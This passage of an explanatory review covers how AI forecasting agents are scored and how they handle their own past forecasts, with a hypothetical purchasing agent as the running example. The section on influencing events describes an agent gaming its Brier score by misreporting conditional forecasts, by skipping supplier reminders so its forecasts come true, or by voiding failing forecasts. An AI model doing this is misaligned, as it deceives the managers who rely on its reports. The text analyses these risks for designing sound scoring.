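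When forecasters answer different questions, organisers can adjust their scores for difficulty. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, estimates how hard each question was from all the methods' results. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the adjusted score is the raw score minus that estimate, plus the average difficulty, so a mediocre score on a hard question can beat a good score on an easy one. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment, subtracting the average Brier score of all the systems on each question. A purchasing agent working alone has no competitors to average over, but it could log a simple reference forecast, such as the supplier's past on-time rate, next to each of its own so that the manager could compare the two.

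Averages also discourage forecasters from answering hard questions. If an agent's average Brier score is 0.15, an honest 50% forecast on a coin flip scores 0.25 and makes the average worse. *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, a short comparison of scoring methods, makes this objection to the average Brier score. Metaculus tournaments instead add up "peer scores". A peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the same question. A skipped question counts as zero, so forecasters gain by answering whenever they expect to beat the others, even on hard questions. FutureSim, a simulated environment for forecasting agents, also gives unanswered questions a fixed score.

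Proper scores can also fail when only the top places matter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about US politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. If the forecaster treats one candidate's win as certain and answers every question to match, they have an even chance of an outstanding score. A calibrated rival will rarely come first. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran large forecasting experiments, published leaderboards of its top 20 forecasters, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) warns that competing for rank may remove the incentive to be honest. A company that runs ten agents for a quarter and keeps the one with the best score could end up with one that gambled and got lucky. Metaculus gives less weight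 to questions that are highly correlated with others, which reduces the reward for such bets. The purchasing agent's manager should be similarly careful with twenty forecasts about deliveries through the same port, since one strike could decide them all.

### Late answers, revisions and unclear outcomes

A forecast usually gets easier as the deadline approaches. One question in the tournament that the Good Judgment Project entered was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013 (*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*). Someone who first answered on 30 March could safely have said 1%. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that a sales forecast with a 1% error is better when made a year before the figures come out than when made five days before.

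Revisions raise the same issue within a single question. The agent gave Halden an 80% chance on 2 March and 35% on 12 March, and the bearings missed the 20 March deadline. The Brier score is 0.64 for the first forecast and 0.12 for the last. Metaculus weights every forecast by how long it stood. Applying the same weighting to the Brier score gives an average of 0.41, from ten days at 0.64 and eight at 0.12. Most of that score comes from the ten days at 80%, when the agent turned down the backup order. A contest can also set how long a question stays open and which forecast counts. In Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (2024), each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted.

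People can also use a log of revisions to measure how well a forecaster responded to new evidence, but this is hard. A forecaster who starts at 90% on the true answer has little room to improve. Jenkins and Cardei found a larger problem when they gave models increasing amounts of evidence about questions that had already resolved. The average probability on the true answer rose from 52% to 69% when the model preparing the evidence had access to the outcome, but only to 57% when it didn't. An audit for explicit hints had flagged only 1.67% of the evidence prepared with access to the outcome. Jenkins and Cardei note that the model without access may have found weaker evidence, but the result is another reason to save the evidence with the forecast.

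Questions that can end early also distort scores. Halden's delivery can resolve Yes on any day up to 20 March, but it can resolve No only on 20 March. If the manager checks the log on 10 March, every delivery that has resolved so far is a success. Forecasters could exploit this by starting near 100% and moving lower as the deadline approached. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over a question's whole planned life, with zeros for the time after an early resolution.

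Old questions that researchers reuse for testing have the same flaw. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered just by knowing that they had already resolved. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring. For the purchasing agent, that means leaving out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already come true.

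Unclear outcomes are a problem mainly because somebody has to decide what to do with them. Finley had a strict rule about funnel clouds, and a storm that ran along a district's border counted against him. The alternative is to declare a question void, which removes it from the score. An agent that can void its own forecasts can in effect delete them, so the resolution criteria should state when a question is void, and someone other than the agent should make the decision. The manager should also see how many forecasts were voided at each probability. If five 80% forecasts were voided when they seemed to be failing, the manager should look at them more closely.

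### The dispute over the Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from a tournament with hardly any control over questions and timing. IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research, ran it from 2011 to 2015. According to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), questions stayed open for weeks or months, and forecasters could give a first estimate at any point and update it later. The Good Judgment Project won the tournament. Mellers and colleagues (2014) had randomly assigned its forecasters to conditions that included training in probability and work in teams, and concluded that both improved accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the four years.

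In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the first two years using item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers a person's ability from their answers while allowing for question difficulty. Their models also controlled for variables that the original analysis had not, such as which questions people chose and when they answered. In the models that fitted best, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed. Traits linked to strategic answering also helped to distinguish the "superforecasters", the project's top performers, from everyone else.

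Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, rejects this conclusion. In her view, knowing which questions to answer and when is part of a forecaster's skill, so a model that removes those choices removes some of the skill. She proposes a joint experiment in which everyone forecasts every event within the same period.

The project assigned people to training at random, so the training probably did improve the trained group's Brier scores. The disagreement is about what the training changed. If it taught people to avoid questions they knew little about, that would help a newspaper columnist, who can choose her topics, but not a manager who needs a probability for every order on the day she places it.

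Other work on the same project gives some reason to trust the simple scores. *An IRT forecasting model* (2017) estimated forecasters' expertise while allowing for the difficulty of the events, and these estimates correlated highly with the forecasters' Brier scores. This suggests that easy questions alone did not determine who scored well, though it doesn't settle whether the timing of forecasts mattered. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu allow for how long before the outcome each forecast came, and they describe forecasting skill as a stable trait.

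An agent's developers can avoid most of this argument by having the harness require a forecast for every order when the agent places it. Nobody then has to estimate how much of the score came from choosing which orders to forecast and when. The developers can score later revisions separately.

### What scored feedback did for human forecasters

Keeping score is more useful if forecasters improve when they see the results. The rain forecasters in Brier's 1950 paper were overconfident. But *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research up to 1980, found weather forecasters quite well calibrated and noted that they typically had several years of experience assessing probabilities. They also learn quickly whether it rained. This fits the idea that feedback helps, but the review compares forecasters with different jobs and experience, so it can't isolate the effect of feedback.

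Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested whether training improves calibration. In their first experiment, people made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and received comprehensive feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

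The speed of the improvement suggests that people mostly learned a simple correction, such as saying 70% where they used to say 85%. An agent could make the same correction from a table of its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, if it has enough forecasts to fill one. Even the first round of feedback in the experiment used 200 answers, and a purchasing agent might need months to collect that many. The weak transfer is a reason to keep separate tables for different kinds of forecast. An agent that is overconfident about deliveries may be too cautious about steel prices, and a single correction for both would make one set of forecasts worse.

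The kind of feedback also matters. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and compared reports of the outcomes with several kinds of feedback on performance. Feedback on calibration improved calibration and made people less likely to give probabilities that were too high. An agent that rereads old entries one at a time gets something closer to a report of outcomes than to feedback on calibration.

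### When the agent can influence the event

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that $q$ is fixed, as does most of the literature on scoring rules. This assumption is wrong for an agent that sends reminders to suppliers and whose forecasts the manager acts on.

Suppose the manager reads the 35% forecast of 12 March and persuades Halden by phone to put on an extra shift, and the bearings arrive on time. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42, although it may have been correct when the agent made it and may be the reason the delivery succeeded. Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a hypothetical government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, where distancing is assumed always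 to prevent them. Any forecast above 50% then leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many.

Announcing a forecast can also make it come true, and then an honest forecast may not score best, even when one exists. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it equals the probability that the forecaster holds *after* announcing it. They show that for any strictly proper score there are cases where another forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and that under fairly mild assumptions this is almost always so.

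Their simplest model can be applied to a delivery. Suppose a haulage firm reads the agent's forecasts and gives priority to shipments that look likely to be ready. If the agent says 70%, the chance of punctual delivery is 70%, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise the real chance by 3 points:

$$f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3\,(p - 0.7)$$

The expected Brier score for stating $p$ is now $(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)(1 - f(p))$. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.210. The best expected score, about 0.201, comes from forecasting 85%, although the real chance is then only 74.5%. Overstating the probability makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the expected score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

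In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast was often far from the probabilities it produced, with a mean distance of 0.10. They proved that a scoring rule for yes-or-no questions can make this error as small as one likes, but such a rule is impractical because it has to make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

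Honesty also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In their example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, readers react to the forecast in a way that would make 10%, 60% and 90% all honest. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the score gives a forecaster choosing between those two no reason to prefer 10%, which would probably save the bank.

Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which state a probability for each possible response. In the Covid example, the forecaster would say that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements are correct whatever the government does. The purchasing agent could write "35% if nobody contacts Halden, 75% if the manager calls today". This works if the forecast affects the delivery only through the manager's response.

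Scoring conditional forecasts brings back the incentive problem, because only one of the conditions comes about. Suppose a company needs a part by tomorrow, one supplier has a 50% chance of delivering it and another has 10%, and the manager will pick whichever the agent rates higher. If the agent reports both numbers honestly, it expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it reports 5% for the better supplier and an honest 10% for the other, the manager picks the worse supplier, the agent expects a score of 0.09, which is better because lower Brier scores are better, and nobody tests the false 5%. Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for the usual scores in such settings. They also show that scores tied to the decision-maker's interests can work under certain conditions. Earlier researchers had proposed that the decision-maker sometimes choose at random, so that every conditional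 forecast has some chance of being tested.

These results concern forecasters who try to optimise their score, so they matter most if developers train an agent on its Brier score, select agents by it or tell the agent to improve it. An agent with no such incentive may still report honestly, but its score remains hard to interpret when people react to the forecasts. An agent that tries to improve its score can also help its forecasts come true, which is even simpler than shading its numbers. For example, after forecasting that a delivery is unlikely, it can neglect to send the supplier a reminder. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds that strictly proper scores do not deter manipulation and constructs a class of rules that does, in a model that includes audits.

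The manager can reduce the problem by scoring forecasts separately according to how much influence the agent had over the outcome. A single buyer can't move the steel price, so the usual proofs hold and the Brier score measures only forecasting. For deliveries, the log would need to include what the agent and the manager did between the forecast and the deadline.

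## FutureSim and Forecast-Dojo: agents that carry their own forecasts forward

Old news is useful for studying how agents handle their own forecasts because an agent can't change the outcome, as it could by speeding up or delaying a delivery. Researchers replay news from after the model's training data ended, one day at a time, and track what the agent does with its earlier forecasts. FutureSim and Forecast-Dojo, two such replays from 2026, had agents forecast the same questions repeatedly over weeks of simulated time, and also tested how the agents performed without their notes.

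### How FutureSim divides the record

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera articles, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 with every question open, and the questions resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. The agent can search a collection of more than seven million news articles, but only those dated up to the current simulated day. The only commands it must use are one to submit a forecast and one to move to the next day, and it decides which questions to work on and when.

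The simulation software keeps a state file with one row per question. Each row holds the resolution criteria, the agent's latest forecast with its date and, after the question resolves, the correct answer. The agent can read this file but not change it. It keeps its own notes in a separate folder, where it can write and delete freely.

This arrangement prevents several of the failures that threatened the Halden forecast. The agent can't grade itself, because another model, DeepSeek V3.2, checks whether a forecast answer matches the correct one. It also can't hide a missing forecast, because the state file lists every question and shows an empty cell for any without one. But each new forecast replaces the old one, so the state file is not a full forecast log. Goel and colleagues' own harness keeps the earlier forecasts by storing each day's submissions in a read-only folder.

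Their harness also clears the context after every simulated day, so only the files remain. Each morning the agent sees the scores of newly resolved questions. It must go through a note-updating phase before it can move on to the next day. The notes consist of up to 1,000 characters per question and a list of general lessons.

### Why no forecast scores zero

The agent has to come up with the possible answers itself. It can name up to five and give each a probability, as long as the total is no more than 100%. Its score on a question is

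$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \sum_{o}(p_o - y_o)^2$$

The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the correct one if the agent left it out. $p_o$ is the agent's probability for answer $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Higher scores are better, unlike with the ordinary Brier score.

Goel and colleagues use the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won, as an example. The score is 1 minus the sum of squared errors, so a forecast of 55% for the Seahawks, 25% for the Chiefs and 10% for the 49ers scores 1 − 0.2025 − 0.0625 − 0.01, or 0.725. An agent that submits nothing is treated as giving the Seahawks a probability of 0, so the sum is $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and the score is 0. A forecast of 55% for the Chiefs, 20% for the Bills, 15% for the Seahawks and 10% for the 49ers scores −0.075, which is worse than submitting nothing, even though the forecast includes the winner.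 Putting 100% on a wrong team scores −1.

A negative average tells a developer something fairly specific. Suppose the agent names one answer with probability $p$, and its real chance of being right is $q$. The score is $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected score is

$$2pq - p^2 = q^2 - (p - q)^2$$

An honest agent's expected score is $q^2$, which is never negative, even if the agent knows very little. The expected score becomes negative only when $p$ is more than twice $q$, for example when the agent says 50% for answers that are right less than a quarter of the time. An agent that averages below zero needs to state lower probabilities, but it doesn't need to stop forecasting.

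### What the agents did

Goel and colleagues tested five models from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 did best, with a correct top answer on 25% of the questions, and was the only one that started with a positive score. The three models with public weights (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus) ended below zero in the harnesses recommended for them, which is worse than answering nothing, but rose above zero in the researchers' own harness. That harness changed the notes, instructions and feedback at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the better notes contributed.

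Qwen3.6 Plus submitted forecasts on only 36.7% of the questions, or about 121 of 330, while the other four models answered all of them. Each unanswered question scored 0, which probably protected its average. The models ranked the same on the questions that all five answered. Scoring an unanswered question as 0 is sensible in a contest, but readers should see the 36.7% next to the average. They can see it because someone other than the agent keeps the list of questions.

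GPT-5.5 was often overconfident. It assigned a probability of at least 50% to 27.4% of its wrong final answers, and at least 75% to 9.1% of them. GLM 5.1 was much more cautious, assigning more than 50% to only 3.7% of its wrong answers, but it rarely revised anything and still did poorly.

### Notes that turn into facts

Across models, Goel and colleagues saw cases where an agent treated reasons and lessons from its own notes as established truth and then made overconfident mistakes. They call this self-conditioning, but don't report how often it happened. The term comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), in which Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied how models do worse on long tasks when they can see their own earlier errors. Showing the model only its most recent steps helped considerably in that study, while telling it to check its work did not solve the problem. But the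 task didn't depend on older information. A forecasting agent can't simply drop its history, because the history contains most of what it has learned about each question.

In one FutureSim experiment, Goel and colleagues stopped the news after the first day but let GPT-5.5 continue through the three months. Its final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when news kept arriving. The agent kept revising its forecasts and grew more and more confident, although it had no new evidence, and its score eventually fell below zero. It could still search old articles and had both its notes and its earlier forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made it more confident.

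Double counting is one way this could happen. Suppose Halden emails the purchasing agent to confirm that it has enough capacity, and the agent decides that this doubles the odds of punctual delivery, from 2:1 to 4:1, or 80%. It writes in its notes that punctual delivery is "very likely". Four days later it reads the note, mistakes it for new evidence and doubles the odds again, to 8:1, or 89%. Making the same mistake again would raise the probability to 94%, even though nothing had happened at Halden since the email. If the agent had written "80%, mainly because of the email of 2 March", it could have seen that its estimate already included the email.

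### Removing the notes, and planting a bad forecast

Notes still helped. When Goel and colleagues removed three models' ability to write and read notes, all three did worse. In the run records, agents used their notes to store feedback from resolved questions, search results and summaries of earlier reasoning. When a search returned weak or outdated material, agents with notes often kept their sensible earlier estimates, while agents without them were more likely to reason from scratch and move too far towards a plausible story. As described, the experiment removed only the notes, so the agents presumably still had their latest forecasts in the state file. If so, the benefit came from remembering the reasons for a forecast as well as the number.

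Another experiment tested what happens when the forecast on file is bad. All five models started from the first-day forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest of them, and could revise them. Jenkins and Cardei point out that comparing how much models update partly measures how wrong they were at the beginning, and the common start avoids this problem. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen hardly improved. None of them reached a score of zero in three months, even though the harness reported that their resolved forecasts were scoring below zero. Any of them could have done better by withdrawing its probabilities on the first day.

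Goel and colleagues conclude that agents fail to move away from bad starting points. That seems to describe the results accurately, but their harness also told agents not to forecast questions from scratch unless they found specific new evidence. An agent that followed this instruction would keep many bad forecasts because no news had appeared about them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure came from the model's own tendency to keep earlier forecasts and how much came from the prompt. The instruction is reasonable when the old forecasts are good, and it may even prevent the gradual rise in overconfidence seen in the run without news. But it does harm when the old forecasts are bad, and an agent usually can't tell whether they are until a fair number of questions have resolved.

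Goel and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 about each question separately, one day before it resolved, without access to any earlier forecast. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 31.2%. The agent may have done better because its old forecasts no longer influenced it, but it also had only one question to work on at a time instead of 330. Its Brier skill score did not improve, because it spread its probabilities badly over the possible answers.

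### Forecast-Dojo's belief notebook

FutureSim's agents choose when to revise their forecasts. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixed the dates instead, so every model forecast the same event at the same times with the same news available. It tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket that the models could not have seen in training. Most events had three or four forecast dates, and each model went through all of them four times, making 3,188 forecasts per model.

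At every date the model started with an empty context. In one condition it had only search tools. In another it also received a "belief notebook" that it had written at the previous date, which was the only thing carried over. One part of the notebook holds the current probabilities and a few open questions. The other is a list of evidence, where each entry gives a fact, its date, the outcomes it makes more or less likely, and a comment on the source. The prompt instructs the model to add entries without deleting any, and to mark a fact as "superseded" when later evidence overrides it. In the example from Ye and colleagues, an early rumour that a regulator was about to approve something stays on the list, marked as superseded, with a comment that it came from a single blog.

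This is close to good record-keeping, but it preserves the evidence better than the forecasts. The notebook has room for only one set of probabilities, so an agent that revises a forecast from 80% to 35% loses the 80%, though it keeps the superseded rumour. The rule against deleting is also only an instruction, and the model could drop or reword an entry when it writes out the notebook again at each date.

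The notebook made research cheaper, lowering the cost per forecast by a median of 24% across the five commercial models, the only ones with comparable prices. The saving ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 33% for GPT-5.5, whose cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90. Nearly all of the saving came after the first date, and it was largest when little had happened since the last forecast, as one would expect if the agents were reusing old findings.

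The forecasts hardly changed. The Brier scores below use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, with lower scores being better. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771, and the market's prices scored 0.498.

| Model | Brier score, no notebook | Brier score, with notebook | Unusable answers, no notebook | Unusable answers, with notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.654 | 0.640 | 5.52% | 1.85% |
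| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.554 | 0.546 | 4.49% | 0.53% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.695 | 0.688 | 18.07% | 11.39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.603 | 0.598 | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.699 | 0.696 | 19.45% | 13.64% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.639 | 0.643 | 1.10% | 1.16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.564 | 0.571 | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| GLM-5 | 0.625 | 0.632 | 1.47% | 1.13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.655 | 0.666 | 1.76% | 1.88% |
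| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.637 | 0.658 | 2.16% | 2.45% |

With the notebook, six models improved and six got worse, and scores worsened by about 0.002 on average. Even the improvements may have little to do with better judgement. When the software can't read any probabilities from an answer, Ye and colleagues score it as if the model had given every outcome the same chance. The share of these unusable answers fell by more than three percentage points for four models, all of which are among the six that improved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Ye and colleagues also compared only the forecasts where it gave a usable answer both with and without the notebook. On those forecasts, the notebook made its score worse by 0.001, a negligible amount.

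Forecasts improved only slightly more slowly with the notebook than without it, so there is little sign that models stuck to an old probability because they could see it. Between the first and the last third of an event, the average Brier score fell from 0.670 to 0.606 without the notebook and from 0.671 to 0.612 with it. The agents saw the old probability together with dated evidence, which may have kept them from relying on the number alone. Models that recorded more newly dated evidence also tended to improve more during an event, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 12 models. The correlation between number of searches and improvement was much weaker, at 0.31. With 12 models this is only suggestive, and models that forecast better may also take better notes.

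Notes helped every model tested in FutureSim but only half of those in Forecast-Dojo, most likely because Forecast-Dojo's agents needed them less. At each date, they had up to 400 tool calls for a single question, so an agent without notes could repeat its research. FutureSim's agents had hundreds of open questions and could also learn from the ones that had resolved, whereas Forecast-Dojo never shows an agent any outcomes. A purchasing agent with forty open orders is in a situation closer to FutureSim's.

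### Models that can see their own first answer

In both replays, agents with notes got their old reasons and evidence along with their old numbers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, isolated the effect of seeing the earlier answer. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked again with the model's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Before answering again, the model also received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was also blanked out.

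The study's main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 21 percentage points, although its own earlier answer is not new evidence. When the answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer. With advice against its first answer, it switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible.

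Kumaran and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the model was just copying the text in front of it. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the display was accurate. In another test, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. Seeing the answer then no longer made it less likely to change the answer, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This suggests that the model had tended to keep its earlier answers because they were its own.

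The effect also appeared in larger models. The gap between hidden and visible answers was 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview. These models are old, and choosing between two latitudes is very different from revising a forecast over several weeks, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current agents.

Hiding the model's earlier answer made its confidence more accurate when it received no advice, but less accurate when the advice opposed that answer. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how confident an ideal reasoner would be, given the model's initial confidence and the stated accuracy of the advice. Without advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost exactly right when its answer was hidden and 21 points too high when it was visible. With opposing advice, its confidence was 30 points too low when its answer was hidden and only 9 points too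 high when it was visible. The model reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have, and when it could see its answer, its attachment to that answer offset much of the overreaction. FutureSim's agents without notes similarly changed their forecasts too much on thin evidence.

### Whether to show the old forecast first

None of these studies compared showing an agent its earlier forecast before it makes a fresh one with showing it afterwards. Together, their results favour asking for the fresh forecast first, at least when something new has happened. An agent that sees its earlier "80%" at the start may defend it or count old reasons twice, but if it never sees that number, it may overreact to one worrying email. If the agent writes a fresh estimate before reading the old one, the harness gets an estimate made without attachment to the old number, and the agent can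 still notice if it has moved too far.

On 12 March, when Halden warns of a delay, the harness could give the agent the delivery question, its resolution criteria and the dated facts from its notes, but not the old probability or the conclusions drawn from it. Suppose the agent answers 25%. The harness logs this, shows the agent its 2 March forecast and reasons, and prompts it for a final number, say 35%. The log should keep both numbers, but the harness has to specify in advance that the final one counts. Otherwise somebody could pick whichever looks better once the bearings have arrived.

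Reusing the dated facts should preserve part of the saving that Ye and colleagues measured, because the agent doesn't have to find everything again. The facts are not entirely neutral, since the agent chose which ones to write down. Forecast-Dojo's notebook also labels each fact with the outcomes it supports, and it would be better for the harness to hide those labels until the agent makes its fresh estimate.

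If nothing has happened since the last forecast, the harness probably shouldn't ask for a new number. In FutureSim's run without news, repeatedly revising forecasts only made them more confident. The harness can instead log, for example, that the agent checked for news on 6 March and found none, and leave its 80% forecast in place. Agents whose resolved forecasts are scoring badly should be an exception, since waiting for news could leave their other bad forecasts in place for months. The harness should ask these agents for fresh estimates on all open questions, without showing them the old ones.

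An agent shown a reference number at the second step may not use it well. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), Yuan, Ding and Vlachos added the current average forecast of human forecasters to the prompt, and the models' updates did not measurably improve. Developers could test the order by showing the old forecast first for a random half of all revisions and second for the rest, then comparing the Brier scores. They would need many forecasts, because even with more than 3,000 for each model in Forecast-Dojo, the notebook changed most scores by little more than the variation between repeated runs. A single purchasing agent's record of a few hundred orders a year would be too small to show which order gives better scores.

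## ForecastCompass and Live-Evo: memories that keep lessons instead of forecasts

Forecast-Dojo's notebook carried evidence from one date to the next on the same question, but hardly improved the forecasts. Other systems carry lessons from resolved questions to new ones, and some have improved forecasts much more. Those gains are probably the best argument for letting an agent choose what to keep from its past. If the lessons from forty deliveries make the forty-first forecast better, a manager might not mind losing the first forty forecasts.

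### How Live-Evo turns bad forecasts into advice

*Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for agents that forecast a steady stream of new questions. Each entry in its "Experience Bank" covers a forecast that went badly and lists the question, the reason for the failure, the information the agent missed, a suggested improvement and a subject category. Each entry also has a weight that starts at 1. A separate store holds advice on how to use these entries, such as a warning not to apply detailed lessons from sports to politics.

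When a question arrives, the model writes two or three search queries. Some rephrase the question, while others describe a type of mistake, such as relying too much on betting odds. The software then scores every entry $e$ for the question $q$:

$$\text{score}(e,q) = w_e \cdot \max_{s}\ \text{sim}(e,s)$$

Here $w_e$ is the entry's weight, and $\text{sim}(e,s)$ measures how close the entry is in meaning to query $s$. The agent receives the five highest-scoring entries, or fewer if some fall below a threshold (0.5 in the paper's main text but 0.3 in its appendix). The model discards entries that don't fit the question and condenses the rest into three to five pieces of advice.

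The agent then makes two separate forecasts, one with the advice and one without. Once the outcome is known, the software changes the weight of every entry it had retrieved:

$$w_e \leftarrow w_e + (B_{\text{without}} - B_{\text{with}})$$

If the advice improved the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.30, each of these entries gains 0.10. If the advice did not improve the score, the model also writes a new warning about how to use past entries.

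After each batch of questions, Live-Evo creates new entries only from the 30% with the worst scores. The model writes a lesson from each and repeats the forecast with it, and Live-Evo keeps the lesson only if the Brier score improves by more than 0.05. This is stricter than saving every plausible lesson, but it tests each lesson on the question that produced it. The model knows its forecast was bad when it writes the lesson, and if the question has two possible answers, this more or less reveals the right one. A lesson could therefore pass just by nudging the agent towards that answer. The weights are a better test because they depend on later questions.

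### How much Live-Evo's memory helped

Zhang and colleagues tested Live-Evo over ten weeks on 500 questions from Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from prediction markets. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025. Its weekly Brier scores averaged 0.189 without memory and 0.148 with it, which they report as a 20.8% improvement. Memory improved the scores in eight of the ten weeks and made them slightly worse only in the first, when few memories had been stored. When the researchers fixed all the weights at 1, the average rose to 0.17, so the weighting seems to account for a large part of the benefit.

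Other models gained much less, with improvements of 3.0% for GPT-4.1, 4.5% for GPT-5-mini and 3.5% for Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models have more room to improve and make more mistakes to learn from. That doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B gained so little, since it started from the same score of 0.19 as GPT-4.1-mini. On FutureX, another benchmark of real future events, the results for four models ranged from a 4.4% improvement to a 1.3% decline for GPT-4.1-mini, which had gained so much on Prophet Arena.

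One of the paper's worked cases also shows how a weight can go up for a bad reason. The agent had to forecast whether Cincinnati or Pittsburgh would win a football game on 16 October 2025. It gave Cincinnati 35% without memory and 55% with it. Cincinnati won, and the software raised the weights of the lessons involved. But the agent cited a close "33-31 victory" in its reasoning for the 55%, and its activity record includes a reference to search results that "confirm the game conclusion", so it had apparently found the final score. Zhang and colleagues filter searches by date, so this may be rare, but nobody could tell from the raised weights alone that it had happened.

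The printed scores for this case are also wrong. The paper's formula sums the squared errors for both teams, which gives 0.845 without memory and 0.405 with it. The paper prints 0.533 and 0.250, and scoring only the winning team doesn't produce those numbers either. Readers can find the error because the paper prints the probabilities next to the scores, whereas Live-Evo's own memory would keep only the change in weight.

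### ForecastCompass: what matters for each type of question

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) organises lessons by type of question. A language model assigns each question to a subcategory, such as "commodity price threshold by date", and the system adds subcategories when questions don't fit the existing ones. After ten weeks of FutureX questions, it had 53 subcategories.

Each subcategory has two memories. The factor memory lists what tends to matter for such questions, along with checks to make, common mistakes and the usual effect on the forecast. For example, an entry for fuel prices says that several consecutive falls in inventories make the price more likely to pass a higher threshold. The reasoning memory covers how to turn evidence into probabilities, and includes a warning against treating reposts of the same news story as independent confirmation.

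After the outcomes are known, the agent analyses each question again, this time with no date limit on its searches. A model compares the original reasoning with this later analysis and the true outcome, and suggests additions or changes to the memory. It then combines the suggestions for similar questions and revises the memory, repeating the process two or three times. To help keep hindsight out, the instructions allow only patterns that appear in at least two events, and they exclude outcomes, exact dates and conclusions about particular people or companies from the memory.

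Chang and colleagues compared ForecastCompass with a memoryless agent and four general-purpose memory systems. Mem0 extracts short facts from past forecasts, Reflexion stores written reflections on them, A-Mem stores the forecasts as linked notes, and Graphiti builds a graph of facts. The table shows average Brier scores over four weeks.

| Memory | Prophet Arena, GPT-5-mini | FutureX, GPT-5-mini | Prophet Arena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | FutureX, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
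|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.266 |
| Mem0 | 0.149 | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.272 |
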